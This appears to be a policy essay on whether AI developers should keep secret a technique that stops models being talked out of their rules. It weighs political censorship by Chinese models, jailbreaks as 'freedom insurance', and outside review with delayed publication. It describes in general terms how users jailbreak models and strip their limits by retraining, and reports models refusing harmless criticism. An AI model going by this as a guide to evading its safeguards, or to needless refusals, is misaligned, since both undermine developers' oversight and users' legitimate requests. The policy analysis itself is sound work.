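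*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models by changing one detail of a request at a time. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse a political request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional country. They were also more likely to refuse help with organizing people than with expressing an opinion, even when the organizers were peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research similarly found that Chinese censors worry more about collective action than about criticism. Liu and colleagues cannot tell whether regulation, training data or something else caused the pattern. The models also refused some harmless criticism, and the strictest models were not the hardest to get around.

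### Would secrecy stop a censor?

That last finding is the best argument for restricting the rule-following technique. Today a determined user can often talk a censored model into answering, and volunteers can remove much of the censorship from a model they have downloaded. Ball and Hackemann mention the view that jailbreaks are a kind of "freedom insurance", like the private networks people use to get around internet censorship. A technique that makes a model follow its rules however users argue would weaken that insurance. If the technique also survived retraining, people abroad who downloaded a Chinese model might be unable to remove its political limits.

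But most users are not that determined. Liu and colleagues cite work by Roberts showing that censorship can succeed just by making information harder to get, because many people give up. A keyword filter and an evasive answer may already stop most users, so a better technique might add little. Governments can also block foreign models entirely, as China does. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the leading American ones by months, which suggests their developers could find a similar technique fairly soon, especially if they knew it existed.

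Restricting the technique would also create a risk unrelated to censorship, because developers without it, including Chinese ones, would release models that are easier to prompt into helping make a poison or carry out a cyberattack.

A developer could test the censorship worry before deciding whether to withhold a technique. It could train one copy of an open-weight model with published techniques and another with the new one, and give both the same political rulebook. Testers would then try to get forbidden answers out of each. If they succeed 60% of the time with the first copy and 55% with the second, there is little reason to keep the technique secret. If they succeed only 5% of the time with the second, the worry is serious. The developer should also check how easily someone can remove the rules by retraining. Without such a result, censorship is a weak reason to withhold a general technique,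 because the evidence shows that censors already have tools that mostly work. The case for restricting biology questions and working jailbreaks is much stronger, because they can directly help someone do harm.

### What a closed group misses

GCHQ's cryptographers were very good, but they still missed digital signatures. A closed group of AI developers could also miss an important use for a method, or a mistake in it. If every member then adopted the method, one mistake could affect all the leading models at once.

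Academics are especially useful for finding such mistakes, because many of them enjoy breaking other people's work and do not sell a competing product. They have also helped to expose censorship. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared the insides of different models and found a feature in both DeepSeek-R1 and the Chinese model Qwen3 that corresponds to alignment with the Chinese government. The researchers used 30 neutral questions, on subjects such as Tiananmen Square and Tibet, to measure how that feature affects the models' answers. They could do this because both models have public weights and earlier researchers had published ways to look inside a model.

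Small developers would lose more directly. Suppose the largest companies share an effective filter only among themselves, and a government then requires every chatbot to block jailbreaks as well as theirs do. A startup without the filter would have to invent its own or buy a model from a competitor. The large companies might never intend this, but they would have little reason to object. Ball and Hackemann already worry that a handful of companies make alignment choices for users everywhere, and sharing safety methods only among themselves would give those companies more power.

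The experts who helped Gekker and colleagues set security priorities seem to have valued both approaches. They ranked trusted systems for sharing threats and incidents second in importance but sixth in cost-effectiveness, where an open collection of security tools and guidance came first. The rankings cover security work in general, so they do not settle what to do with a sensitive training method, but they suggest that companies could do a lot of good by publishing whatever is safe to publish.

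### Outside reviewers and publication dates

A few well-chosen outside reviewers, such as the independent auditors that Ball and Hackemann call for, could make finding a mistake in a method much more likely. Suppose a method has a serious mistake, and each of 30 engineers at the member companies has a 1% chance of noticing it. The chance that at least one of them notices is about 26%. Adding ten outside specialists who each have a 20% chance raises this to about 92%. If every reader has a 0.1% chance of leaking the method in a year, adding the specialists raises the yearly risk of a leak from about 3% to 4%. The figures are only illustrative, but people who are good at finding mistakes are probably worth the extra risk.

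The companies should not choose these reviewers alone, since they might prefer people who rarely object. The appeals committee for cryptography papers had a majority from outside the NSA, and a panel for AI methods could have a majority from outside the companies. The panel would also need permission to say publicly that a method had failed, even if it could not explain how the method worked.

Companies already give vetted outsiders early access to some powerful systems. In September OpenAI said it would initially limit the strongest cybersecurity abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI can cut off a tester who misuses a model on its servers, but it cannot take back a training method once a reviewer has learned it. Reviewers could test models trained with and without the method,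 which would let them do some of their work without learning it. Ball and Hackemann also want standard tests for political bias and suppressed information that outsiders can run without a developer's cooperation.

Delayed publication would eventually let everyone else check the method too. One precedent is a 1980 National Science Foundation grant to Adleman, which required researchers to let the foundation review any results that might need classification before publishing them. If the foundation didn't finish its review within 60 days, the researchers could publish, so officials could not block a paper by doing nothing. A group of AI developers could similarly agree to publish each shared method after a year unless the outside panel votes to extend the delay and gives its reasons. Most methods would then be published eventually, though a company that disliked the rule could avoid it by not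 sharing its best methods with the group.
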